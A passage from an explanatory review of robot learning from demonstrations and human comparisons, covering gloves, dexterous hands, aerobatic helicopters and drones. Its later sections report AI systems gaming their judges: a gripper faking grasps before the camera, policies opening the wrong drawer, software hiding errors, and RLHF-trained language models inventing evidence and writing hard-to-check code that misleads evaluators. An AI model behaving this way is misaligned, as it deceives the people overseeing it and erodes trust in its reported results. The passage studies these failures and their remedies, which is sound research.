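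The paper also converts these times into hourly rates, but one rate doesn't match its time. The times of 13.1 and 14.5 seconds correctly convert to about 275 and 248 demonstrations an hour. For teleoperation, 112.3 seconds converts to 32 an hour, but the paper gives 84, which would require a demonstration about every 43 seconds. The paper does not explain the difference. The gloves are almost eight times as fast as teleoperation according to the times, but only about three times as fast according to the printed rates.

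A glove recording contains no robot commands, so software still has to convert the hand movements into them. To make the recordings easier to use, Chen and colleagues put the same kind of touch sensor on the robot's fingers as on the gloves. Policies trained on the recordings succeeded in 86% of trials across the four tasks, whereas policies that used only camera images succeeded in 18%. With the pipette, where the hand has to squeeze a rubber bulb by the right amount, the success rates were 83% and 7%.

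A person comparing video clips also has only camera images to judge from. They can see whether liquid comes out of the pipette, but can only guess how hard the fingers are squeezing.

### Turning an object within the hand

To turn a pen end over end with one hand, some of your fingers hold the pen while another lets go, finds a new place and pushes, and then the fingers change roles. Roboticists call this finger gaiting. Using a screwdriver requires it too. The hand has to pick up the tool, turn it until the tip points down, shift to a grip on the handle, and then rotate the handle repeatedly without letting it slip. A badly placed finger at any step can make the hand drop the tool.

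An operator who steers every joint has to get the movements right without feeling the hand's contact with the object. Yin and colleagues proposed that the person indicate roughly where the fingers should go, while a controller trained in simulation computes movements that keep hold of the object.

They first used reinforcement learning to train policies that move objects from one grip to another nearby. The policies produced 10 billion recorded steps, or almost 32 years of handling objects. A second network then learned from these records which finger movements are typical in each situation. It is a diffusion model, which generates a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in stages.

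In use, a glove measures the movement the operator wants. The computer draws the robot's movement Δ*x* from a distribution proportional to

$$p(\Delta x\mid o)\;e^{-D(\Delta x,\,\Delta x_{\text{operator}})} .$$

The first part is high for movements that the simulated policies often made in the robot's current state *o*. The second part falls as *D*, the squared distance between the movement and the operator's, increases. Suppose the operator starts to lift a finger that is supporting the object. Copying the operator exactly has a distance of 0, so the second part is 1, but the first part might be only 0.001 if such a movement is rare in the simulated records. Keeping the finger in place might have a first part of 0.05 and a distance of 2, which makes the second part 0.135. The product is about 0.007, so the robot is roughly seven times as likely to keep the finger in place as to lift it.

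The researchers tested this with an Allegro hand, which has 16 joints, and two operators, who had up to 30 minutes to get used to each system. The task, in four versions, was to turn an object to a given orientation. The operators failed all 80 attempts without the controller and succeeded in 44 of 80 with it.

Using tools remained difficult. Of 20 attempts with a screwdriver, 16 got as far as turning it, 11 reached the right grip, 5 lined it up with the bolt and 3 tightened the bolt. With a syringe, 4 of 20 attempts succeeded. The controller also kept its grip when the operator opened their hand to release an object, so the operator had to switch the controller off.

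Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had considerably more success in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* with a controller trained on human movements. They used motion capture to record a person handling each object for 50 minutes. Software adapted the recordings to the robot's hand, moving fingertips onto the object's surface and correcting positions where a finger would pass through it. Reinforcement learning in simulation then found the motor commands, as it did for the flips learned from motion capture.

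*DeepMimic* rewarded a simulated humanoid for matching the recording at every moment, whereas Li and colleagues mainly rewarded the hand for reaching a series of targets in order. To reach a target, the hand had to bring the object within 1 centimeter and 10 degrees of its goal and each fingertip within 3 centimeters of its goal. Between targets, the controller could choose where to touch the object and when to let go. In a simulated test with a screwdriver, this controller reached about 179 targets in a row, while one trained to follow the recording frame by frame reached fewer than three. Robot fingers can't always copy a person's contacts with an object, and training the controller to match every frame left it little room to find its own.

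During teleoperation, motion capture tracks the operator's fingertips and the object's position, and the controller tries to reproduce both. The researchers compared this method with direct retargeting on a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, making 15 attempts at each task.

| Task | Direct retargeting | With the trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a cylinder | 1 | 12 |
| Turn a rectangular block | 4 | 12 |
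| Turn a rabbit figure | 0 | 10 |
| Drive in and pull out nails with a hammer | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep with a brush in two directions | 0 | 11 |
| Tighten a screw | 1 | 11 |
| Screw in a light bulb and remove it | 0 | 13 |

Success rose from 5.7% to 75.2%. Two other teleoperation methods failed every attempt. One was based on DexterityGen, but its failure is weak evidence about the original system. DexterityGen's developers had not released their software, so Li and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced a central training step with their own controller. They also used a different hand.

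This improvement requires separate recordings and a separate controller for every object. Each controller takes about a day to train on four graphics processors, and the operator needs a motion-capture system. The hammer sometimes shifted in the robot's hand when it struck a nail, because the simulation had not included such impacts. In other failures, a finger got stuck against the object, or the controller could not find a new grip. The researchers attribute these last failures to the lack of touch sensing, since the controller cannot detect whether a finger is pressing or sliding.

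With this kind of assistance, the operator chooses what should happen to the screwdriver, but the controller produces the recorded finger commands, so the operator has not shown the robot how to use its fingers. The recordings still work as training data. Policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task and run without an operator installed a light bulb in 7 of 15 trials, drove nails in 11 and swept with a brush in 6. In DexterityGen, the controller learned finger skills from simulated practice and did not require recordings of people, so the operator contributed only the plan.

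### Hand skills without demonstrations

In 2018, OpenAI's Dactyl project trained a policy in simulation, without demonstrations, to turn a block to a requested orientation, then ran it on a real Shadow Hand. The following year, OpenAI used similar methods to make the hand manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the policy carried out the turns.

Nobody had to judge these movements either, because a computer can measure how far a block is from the requested orientation and whether the hand has dropped it. A reward formula written by a person was therefore enough. According to Yin and colleagues, such formulas become much harder to write for long tasks with many changes of contact. They can also produce movements that complete a task but look strange or would strain a real hand.

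In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained simulated Shadow Hands on tasks such as catching objects, handling a pen and opening a bottle. Each hand has 24 joints and takes 20 independent commands. The trained policies sometimes twisted the fingers around each other or stretched them into awkward poses, and the team used human comparisons to address this.

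Five people watched pairs of videos of the same task and chose the one in which the movement looked more human, or answered "not sure". Each answer took 10 to 20 seconds, and the researchers collected 1,000 in each of four rounds, which adds up to 11 to 22 hours of judging. After each round, the researchers fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the policies further on the sum of its output and the hand-written reward for the task.

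The comparisons could only influence the hands' style of movement, not teach them their tasks. Before the first round, the researchers selected versions of the policies that could already complete their tasks. The reward model received only the hand's joint positions and commands, in stretches of about a third of a second. It had no information about the object, so it could not have distinguished opening a bottle from making the same movements in empty air. Leaving out the object kept the model general enough to use on many tasks.

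In the final evaluation, people preferred the newly trained policies in 35.7% of comparisons and the original ones in 13.4%, and were unsure in 50.9%. After the first round, the preference had been only 25.1% to 22.2%. The five people who gave the training answers also did the evaluation, so the result shows that the policies moved closer to these people's taste, but not that others would agree. The many unsure answers suggest that differences in finger movement are hard to see, which Ding and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

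Making the movement more human lowered the average success rate from 55% to 47% on the 17 tasks used in training. On four new tasks, the rate barely changed, from 48% to 47%, and people still preferred the new policies by 24.9% to 13.0%. On four of the training tasks, the researchers also tried a hand-written alternative that penalized torque and energy use. It cut average success from 71% to 45%, and the hands stopped opening the bottle. With the comparisons, success on those tasks was 69%. Other weights for the penalties might have lowered success less, but finding good ones is part of the work that comparisons avoid.

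Ding and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations, which can take minutes each and require special equipment. They did not collect demonstrations for the same tasks, so the study cannot show which method gives better results for the same effort. Gloves have also improved since 2023, and a DexViTac demonstration takes about as long as one of these comparisons.

The researchers also tried the method on a real Shadow Hand, using one task with a pen and another that involved moving an object. Policies trained in simulation with the finished reward model moved the real hand smoothly. But all the comparisons used to train the reward model came from simulated videos, and the rewards for completing the tasks were still hand-written. The experiment therefore showed that a preference for natural movement could transfer to a real hand, but it did not test whether people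 could teach a real hand a new skill by comparing its attempts. Judges would also have to tell from video whether the fingers have a firm grip, and they could be misled, as happened when a simulated gripper only appeared to be holding an object.

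## Acrobatic drones and helicopters

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, takes only four commands: its total thrust and its rate of rotation around each of three axes. A model helicopter also takes four. A pilot's radio transmitter has two sticks with two axes each, so the pilot can give all four commands at once. A computer can record these commands during a flight, and the recording is a demonstration in the strict sense.

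Aerobatics are hard to demonstrate because they require skill and speed. According to *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues, 2020), pilots need many years of practice to safely master a barrel roll or a power loop, a vertical circle in which the drone is upside down at the top. Even a tiny mistake can wreck the aircraft. Few people can demonstrate aerobatics, but a machine can learn a great deal from an expert's flights.

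### Combining several imperfect flights

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) taught model helicopters weighing about 5 kilograms to fly entire airshows. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* identifies their expert as Garett Oku. He could fly aerobatics with helicopters he had never seen before, but even he couldn't fly a difficult maneuver perfectly. He made about ten attempts at each one, and the researchers kept the best five or so.

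The pilot's mistakes varied from flight to flight while his intention stayed the same, so the researchers tried to work out the flight he had intended. Averaging the recordings moment by moment would not work. If one flip starts slightly later than another, at some moment the helicopter is upright in one recording and upside down in the other. Averaging the two might put it on its side, and the full averaged path may be impossible for any helicopter to fly.

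The researchers instead treated every recording as a distorted copy of a single unknown flight. In simplified form,

$$y_j=z_{\tau(j)}+d_j+\text{noise}.$$

Here *y<sub>j</sub>* is the helicopter's state and the pilot's commands at moment *j* of a recording, and *z* is the intended flight. The pilot may fly a maneuver faster or slower than intended, so τ(*j*) matches moment *j* to a moment of the intended flight. The term *d<sub>j</sub>* is a gradual drift in position. The intended flight must also roughly agree with a model of the helicopter's physics fitted to 20 minutes of other flying.

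Both the intended flight and the timing of each recording are unknown at first, so the computer alternates between estimating one and the other. It stretches or compresses each recording in time to match its current estimate of the flight, calculates the most probable flight from the aligned recordings, and repeats. Suppose five aligned recordings put the helicopter at an average height of 21 meters at some moment, while the physics model predicts 20 meters based on the moment before. If the computer gives the prediction the same weight as one recording, it estimates the height as (20 + 5 × 21) / 6, or about 20.8 meters. The full calculation also takes later moments into account.

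The researchers could add the kind of advice an instructor gives a beginner, such as to keep a flip in one place. The aligned recordings also showed where the physics model was wrong. In some maneuvers, its error in vertical acceleration reached three times the acceleration of gravity, and the researchers corrected the model separately for each part of the maneuver.

A controller then flew the helicopter along the inferred path. Twenty times a second, it recalculated the best commands for the next two seconds. On its first attempt at one airshow, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 meters. Data from its own flights helped reduce this to 1.75 meters. The helicopter usually followed the path more consistently than the pilot had, and the pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

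This is only one pilot's opinion, but he recognized flying that was better than his own, which is the ability the 2017 claim relies on. He could already fly these maneuvers, though, so his opinion is weak evidence about judges who can't.

Demonstrations also worked for the tic-toc, a maneuver in which the helicopter swings backward and forward with its tail toward the ground, like an upside-down clock pendulum. Abbeel and colleagues had tried extensively to write a path for it by hand and repeatedly failed. The helicopter flew the maneuver on the first attempt once they inferred the path from demonstrations.

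A demonstration didn't even have to show the whole maneuver. In "chaos", which many consider the hardest maneuver, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning rapidly around its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only flips in place. The researchers separated the spin from the rest of the control problem and set it to 320 degrees a second. At that rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between control updates, so the controller adjusted each command for the turn. The helicopter was able to sustain the full maneuver.

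### A computed expert in place of the pilot

Kaufmann and colleagues trained a quadrotor to fly aerobatics without a human demonstrator. It had to use only its own camera and motion sensors, which is hard because fast rotation blurs the images. In a simulator, where the drone's exact position, speed and orientation are available, a controller used them to calculate the right commands. A policy that received only sensor data learned to copy those commands.

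The training used DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right action in states the learner has reached. A human pilot would find it very difficult to give correct commands for a tumbling drone that someone else is flying, but the computed expert can do it at every time step. At first, the simulator carried out the learner's commands only when they were close to the expert's, and the researchers relaxed this limit as training went on. The learner needed 150 simulated flights.

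The expert still needed a path to follow, which the researchers defined geometrically. At the top of a loop of radius *r*, a drone moving at exactly √(*rg*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, would be in free fall and need no thrust. Without thrust, the researchers could not calculate which way the drone should point, so they required a speed at least 10% higher. For a radius of 1.5 meters, √(*rg*) is 3.8 meters per second, so the minimum was 4.2 meters per second, and they chose 4.5.

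A real quadrotor then flew power loops, barrel rolls and Matty flips (a kind of backward loop) without any further training. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each maneuver. An attempt counted as a success if the drone flew the maneuver correctly and the safety pilot did not have to intervene.

Software can therefore demonstrate maneuvers that take a person years to learn, if someone can write down the path. That is easier for a quadrotor than for a helicopter, because a quadrotor can follow almost any smooth path of position and heading within its physical limits, and the path determines how the drone must tilt and how much thrust it needs. But the geometry of a circle isn't enough to determine which of two flyable loops looks better.

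### Races against champion pilots

In racing, a stopwatch is enough to tell which flight is better. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone trained without human demonstrations or comparisons. Swift learned in simulation from a hand-written reward for getting closer to the next gate and keeping it in view. The researchers then used data from real flights to make the simulation more accurate and trained the policy further.

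Swift and the human pilots gave their drones the same four kinds of command. After the pilots had practiced on the track for a week, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, taking five of nine, four of seven and six of nine. Its fastest race time was half a second better than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone.

Part of Swift's advantage was its reaction time. Swift responded to its sensor readings in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 milliseconds on average. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers 1.1 meters in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 meters in 220. Practice can't remove this delay. A pilot can anticipate the next turn but can't correct an unexpected error until the drone has flown several more meters.

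Swift raced in an experiment run by its own researchers, whereas the drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) won an independently organized contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its network sent commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second. A pilot can't control the motors this directly, because the sticks set rotation rates and an onboard controller works out the motor speeds. The network learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, again without copying a pilot.

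The drone beat three human world champions in successive knockout races. It finished the first two in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The official results list no times for its opponents in those races or for either drone in the final, so crashes probably helped decide the tournament. The drone was also faster than the two human pilots who lost in the semifinals, who took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they raced each other. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first such win in an international competition, but dates it to November 2025, which conflicts with the researchers' account.

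People could still win in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine contest (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The contest went to the last race, in which the drone hit a gate and could not recover (DroneLife, 2026).

Imitating champions would have set too low a target for the fastest of these drones. But the racing results don't show a need for human judges either, because a formula for progress around the track was enough. Comparisons are more useful in aerobatics, where spectators care about smoothness and timing as well as whether the drone completes the loop.

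### Learning a power loop from comparisons

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, extended the 2017 preference method to a quadrotor. Their drone learned to fly repeated power loops in simulation. It first earned reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that its early attempts would be varied. An annotator or a program then compared 1.25-second clips of its flight.

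The reward model consists of five networks. Each predicts a reward for every moment of a clip, and the method uses both the average of the five predictions and their spread, measured as a standard deviation. For a whole clip, it adds up the averages to get a total μ. It squares the spreads, adds them up and takes the square root to get the uncertainty σ of that total. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

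$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*.

If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, however much the networks disagree. The new formula gives A a 92% chance if each total has an uncertainty of 0.5, but only 64% if each has an uncertainty of 2. If the annotator prefers B, the penalty used to adjust the networks is 2.5 at the lower uncertainty and 1.0 at the higher. An unexpected answer therefore causes a large correction only when the networks agreed.

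The calculation assumes that errors at different moments are independent. This is doubtful, since a network that overrates upside-down flight will probably do so throughout the top of a loop. The errors would then add up instead of partly canceling out, and σ would be too small.

Merk and colleagues made three further changes:

- An extra penalty keeps the average spread near a chosen value. Without it, the five networks could become identical, and their agreement would carry no information.
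- The drone earns a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree. This sends it toward behavior about which new answers would be most useful.
- Before each round of fitting, the computer tests the networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from scratch.

They called the complete method Reward Ensemble under Confidence, or REC. To measure its performance, they used 1,000 synthetic labels from a hand-written reward for the power loop and scored the trained drones with the same reward. Each result below averages the best scores from three training runs.

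| What the drone trained on | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| Comparisons, older method | 238.9 | 157.5 |
| Comparisons, with the new preference formula | 281.0 | 187.4 |
| As above, with the bonus for disagreement | 153.9 | 174.2 |
| As above, with restarts (REC) | 382.4 | 80.8 |

REC averages 88.4% of the score from training on the hand-written reward, while the older method averages 55.2%. The gap of 143.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation between the older method's runs, and three runs of each method are too few to establish the size of the improvement. The reference score is also uncertain, because the runs with the hand-written reward varied the most.

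Merk and colleagues credit the new formula and the bonus with the largest gains. That fits their results on a simulated walking robot, but not on the drone, where the bonus lowered the score by 127 points and the restarts then raised it by 228. They attribute the large differences between runs to exploration, because the drone often completed no more than half a flip. As in Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator can't choose a good loop until the drone has flown something close to one.

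Because the labels were synthetic, the 88.4% figure doesn't show how well REC learns from a person.

### A person and a formula judge the same clips

In a separate experiment, one person compared 1,064 pairs of clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them, leaving 1,000 usable labels. The process took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training, which works out to 16 seconds per pair. Some of that time went to computation, so the figure isn't comparable with the three to five seconds per answer in 2017.

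The researchers also checked which clip in each pair the hand-written reward would have favored.

| | Annotator preferred clip 1 | Annotator preferred clip 2 | Annotator called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favored clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favored clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding the 76 ties leaves 924 pairs. The annotator and the formula agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of them, or 60.7%. Given how often each picked clip 1, they would agree on about 50% by chance.

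The formula itself suggests some reasons for the disagreement. Apart from small penalties for jerky commands, it gives

$$r=0.5\,v-3\,p,$$

where *v* is the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a maximum, and *p* is its distance from the vertical plane of that circle. If 4 meters per second is within the maximum, a drone moving at that speed but half a meter outside the plane earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A drone crawling around the circle at 1 meter per second, exactly in the plane, earns the same. Many viewers would probably prefer the faster loop.

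Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression. They rule out inexperience as an explanation, because the annotator had designed the formula and knew exactly what the task was.

Someone who knows the task may still answer inconsistently, and the study doesn't report how often the annotator would have given the same answer twice. Mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the result, since they would have to affect 39% of the answers, and on Atari only 5% to 10% were wrong. The choice of pairs could explain more of it. The computer picked some pairs because the five networks disagreed about them, and the clips in these pairs were probably closer in quality than those in pairs chosen at random. The formula and the annotator might agree more often on random pairs.

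The disagreement also doesn't show whose judgment was better. If the goal is a loop that the annotator likes, the annotator's answers define success, but another person might like a different loop. Merk and colleagues leave studies with several independent annotators for future work.

### From the simulator to a 220-gram drone

The researchers ran the trained policies on a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. The policy taught by the annotator flew continuous power loops, as did the policies trained on the hand-written reward and on synthetic labels, including the one that used the older preference method. This shows that learning from comparisons can produce a policy that works outside the simulator. It doesn't show that REC was necessary, and the paper gives no success rates for the real flights.

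The annotator also taught the drone a vertical figure eight, and the real drone flew that too. The researchers wrote no reward formula for this maneuver and kept all the settings from the power loop. This is stronger evidence that comparisons can convey a new goal, although it comes from one maneuver taught by one person. Merk and colleagues suggest that non-experts could specify new skills in the same way, but the annotator here was an expert.

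Merk and colleagues contrast their method with imitation, which requires high-quality demonstrations. But they did not train a policy on a pilot's flights, so their study can't show how the two compare. Pilots can fly power loops, and a real drone trained with the computed expert of 2020 had already flown them successfully in ten attempts out of ten. By using comparisons, the researchers needed neither a pilot nor a written path, but they did need several hours of an annotator's attention.

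The annotator's view of the flight was also incomplete. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the shape of a drone's path but not its rotation commands or the energy it uses. Viewers in 2017 similarly could not see a robot's torques. The hand-written reward, however, included a small penalty for rough commands, which a viewer could not have applied by eye.

The camera angle also affects what viewers can judge. From a camera directly facing the loop, a viewer can easily see whether the circle is round, but a drone drifting toward or away from the camera appears to change only slightly in size. The formula heavily penalizes this drift. From the side, the drift would be obvious, but the circle would look like a vertical line. Merk and colleagues propose showing annotators several views at once, or adding information about the drone's commands to the picture. Abbeel and colleagues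 had this kind of information in their flight logs, which showed that their helicopter needed less thrust control for flips and rolls than it had with an earlier controller.

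## The simulated gripper that only appeared to grasp

A drone that drifts away from the camera is still flying a loop, so a judge who misses the drift overrates a partly good attempt. A bad viewing angle can also make a complete failure look like a success. In its 2017 announcement of the preference method, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people judged its attempts on a screen. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

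OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth. It published an animation of the false grasp but no numbers, so we don't know how often people were fooled or how well the robot grasped afterward.

The robot didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, though the announcement describes policies like this as ones that "trick the evaluators". Some early attempts probably left the gripper in front of the object by chance. If people preferred those clips, reinforcement learning would have made such attempts more common. Letting people answer that two clips can't be compared offers little protection, because a person who is fooled sees no reason to give that answer.

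### Whether a demonstration would have helped

People could probably have demonstrated this task, since they can steer a gripper to an object with a gamepad, and an operator in a simulator can check the grasp by lifting the object. But they misjudged the behavior, so the case is evidence against the second half of the 2017 claim, that people can still judge what they can't demonstrate.

OpenAI did not report trying a demonstration. Whether one would have prevented the false grasp depends on how the robot used it. With behavioral cloning, the policy would have learned to copy the commands from actual grasps. It might still have missed the object, but training would not have rewarded it for a miss that looked like a grasp on camera.

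If training had then continued with people's comparisons, the robot would have started close to a real grasp, but its reward would still have been based on mistaken answers. A penalty for departing from the operator's commands, like the one in the 2018 Atari experiments, would have kept the robot close to those commands only while the penalty outweighed that reward.

The Atari researchers' automatic labels might have helped more, because they mark the demonstrator's clip as better without anyone looking at it. A reward model that receives the positions of the gripper and the object could learn from these labels what the judge can't see. A film of a real grasp from the same camera would not have helped, because it would look just like the fake.

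### What happens when a fake looks as good as a grasp

Suppose an attempt can end in a miss, a real grasp or a fake one, and people prefer a real grasp to an obvious miss nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two attempts' total rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, here ln 9, or about 2.2. If a miss has a total of 0, a real grasp has 2.2. The fake looks identical to the real grasp, so people choose each half the time. The difference between their totals is therefore ln 1, or 0, and the fake also gets 2.2.

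The robot's skill then determines what it learns. Suppose it succeeds in 50% of its attempts at a real grasp and 90% of its attempts at a fake one, which only requires moving the gripper in front of the object. A real attempt earns 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 on average and a fake one 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, so training favors the fake. The robot then stops practicing real grasps, so it has little chance to improve at them.

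Suppose the fake looks slightly better, perhaps because the gripper covers the object more neatly, and people now choose it 60% of the time. This raises its total by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to 2.6. A fake attempt then scores 2.34 on average, more than the 2.2 for a real grasp that never fails, so practice can no longer solve the problem. Collecting more answers from the same camera only measures the judges' mistaken preference more precisely. If white lines let people recognize the fake as a miss, its total falls to 0, and real grasping scores higher on average even at a 50% success rate.

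Early in training, real and fake grasps can increase together. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula for training that keeps a policy near its starting point:

$$\text{new share}\;\propto\;\text{old share}\times e^{R/\beta}.$$

Here *R* is an outcome's reward, and a smaller β lets training change the policy more. Suppose the robot starts with 90% misses, 8% fakes and 2% real grasps, fakes and real grasps each earn a total reward of 2.2, and β is 1. Training multiplies the shares of fakes and real grasps by 9. After the shares are rescaled to total 100%, the robot misses in 50% of attempts, fakes in 40% and grasps in 10%. Someone who tracked only real grasps would see a fivefold improvement.

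Luo and colleagues measured this pattern on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a network that scores camera images, gave high scores to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead. In simulation, training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. On a real arm, the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before this training to 24.2% after it, compared with 10.0% after training on whether the right drawer had opened. The judge in this study was a network, and the wrong drawer was in plain view, so the results show how training can make a high-scoring failure more common, whatever the reason for the score.

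### A theorem about judges with a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens in general when judges see only part of a machine's behavior. In their model, a judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares attempts by their expected value under that belief. The training method treats these comparisons as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it finds the policy that looks best to the judge.

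Let *J* be a policy's true average value and *J*<sub>obs</sub> its average value in the judge's eyes. The judge overrates some attempts and underrates others. If *E*<sup>+</sup> is the average amount of overrating and *E*<sup>−</sup> the average amount of underrating, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^{+}-E^{-}.$$

Suppose that no policy is both the best-looking and the truly best. Then the best-looking policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower *J* than the truly best one, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means the judge overrates the best-looking policy more, underrates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better partly because the judge overrates it more, and overjustification when a policy reduces the judge's underrating at the expense of its real performance.

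Both can happen with a gripper. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a fake is worth 0, and a judge who sees the ambiguous picture thinks there is an 80% chance that the grasp is real. The judge then values the real grasp and the fake equally, at 0.8. If faking is easier, the robot does better in the judge's estimate by faking, which is deceptive inflation.

The robot might also be able to lift the object and turn it in front of the camera. This removes all doubt but takes time, so suppose it is worth 0.9. It looks better to the judge than a quick grasp, which is really worth 1 but looks worth 0.8 because the picture is ambiguous. Choosing the display for this reason is overjustification. If a more trusting judge saw a 95% chance of a real grasp, the quick grasp would look worth 0.95, and the robot would have no reason to show the object.

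In the paper's examples, software installs programs while a person reads a log file. If the person isn't suspicious enough when an error message is missing, the software learns to hide its errors. If the person distrusts a silent log too much, the software learns to print long reports that nobody wants.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the judge chooses according to expected value with the usual random errors. Lang and colleagues consider this model of human judgment optimistic. The theorem also assumes that the judge doesn't know exactly what policy the machine follows, since a perfect reasoner who knew the policy could estimate its value without watching. It describes which kinds of failure to expect when a policy's apparent value differs from its actual value, but not how often that happens.

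Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the judge's limited view by building the judge's beliefs into the training method. In four small tests with a simulated judge, ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected method found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction cannot always work. If two outcomes always produce the same picture, the judge's answers depend only on a weighted average of their values, and no number of answers can separate the two values. When a fake grasp looks exactly like a real one, the judge has to be shown a different picture.

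### Judges with three or ten minutes

A judge can also miss evidence for lack of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on approval makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the preference method when it is applied to language models.

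In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own inputs.

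The researchers used 250 questions per task and compared each model before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of answers to this kind of question and the other to the general preferences of chatbot users. Evaluators did not know which version had produced an answer.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
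|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540).

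After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so students relied on running it. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, while the earlier model's incorrect programs typically failed the first.

Flaws in the reward appear to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved and, when they were wrong, misled evaluators far less often.

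The programming result is less direct than the reading results because its reward didn't use people's answers. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for a problem. The researchers chose this rule after seeing how students checked programs, and it agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). The models were also small, and the evaluators could report only how confident they were that an answer was right. More time might have helped these evaluators, unlike judges who can't follow a piece of work even when they can see all of it.

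### More cameras

A second camera is the obvious remedy for a gripper that hides the object. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested this by having a network classify 180 recordings of a real robot stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt or clearing a desk. A third of the attempts had succeeded, a third had partly succeeded and a third had failed. The network classified 151 recordings correctly (83.9%) with one view and 167 (92.8%) with several, so the extra views removed more than half of the errors.

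The views have to be combined properly. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, point out that a cube on top of another can look much the same to a camera as a cube behind it. They had networks estimate how far a simulated task had progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For stacking cubes, seen from angles far outside those used in training, the average error was 0.135 with one camera, 0.143 when separate estimates from two cameras were averaged, and 0.045 when a network processed both views together.

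Across four tasks, joint processing reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. The joint network also received information about the cameras' positions, so the second view doesn't account for the whole difference. Averaging can fail because a camera with a blocked view still produces an estimate, which gets as much weight as the estimate from a camera with a clear view. For human judges, this suggests showing both views to the same person instead of collecting votes from people who each see one.

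Neither result shows that a robot would stop faking grasps. Tu and colleagues did not train a policy on their network's estimates, and the *Robo-Dopamine* test measured only how well the network classified finished recordings. A robot trained with two cameras could still find a position that looks like a grasp from both.

Luo and colleagues trained policies on altered images. After each simulated attempt, their software put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, redrew the images and had Robometer score them again. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 percentage points instead of 10.9, and successes rose by 14.1. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%, less than half the rate with the original images. This method only works when training takes place in a simulator, but a simulator could just as easily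 redraw a doubtful grasp from the side.

### Outcomes, tools and assistants

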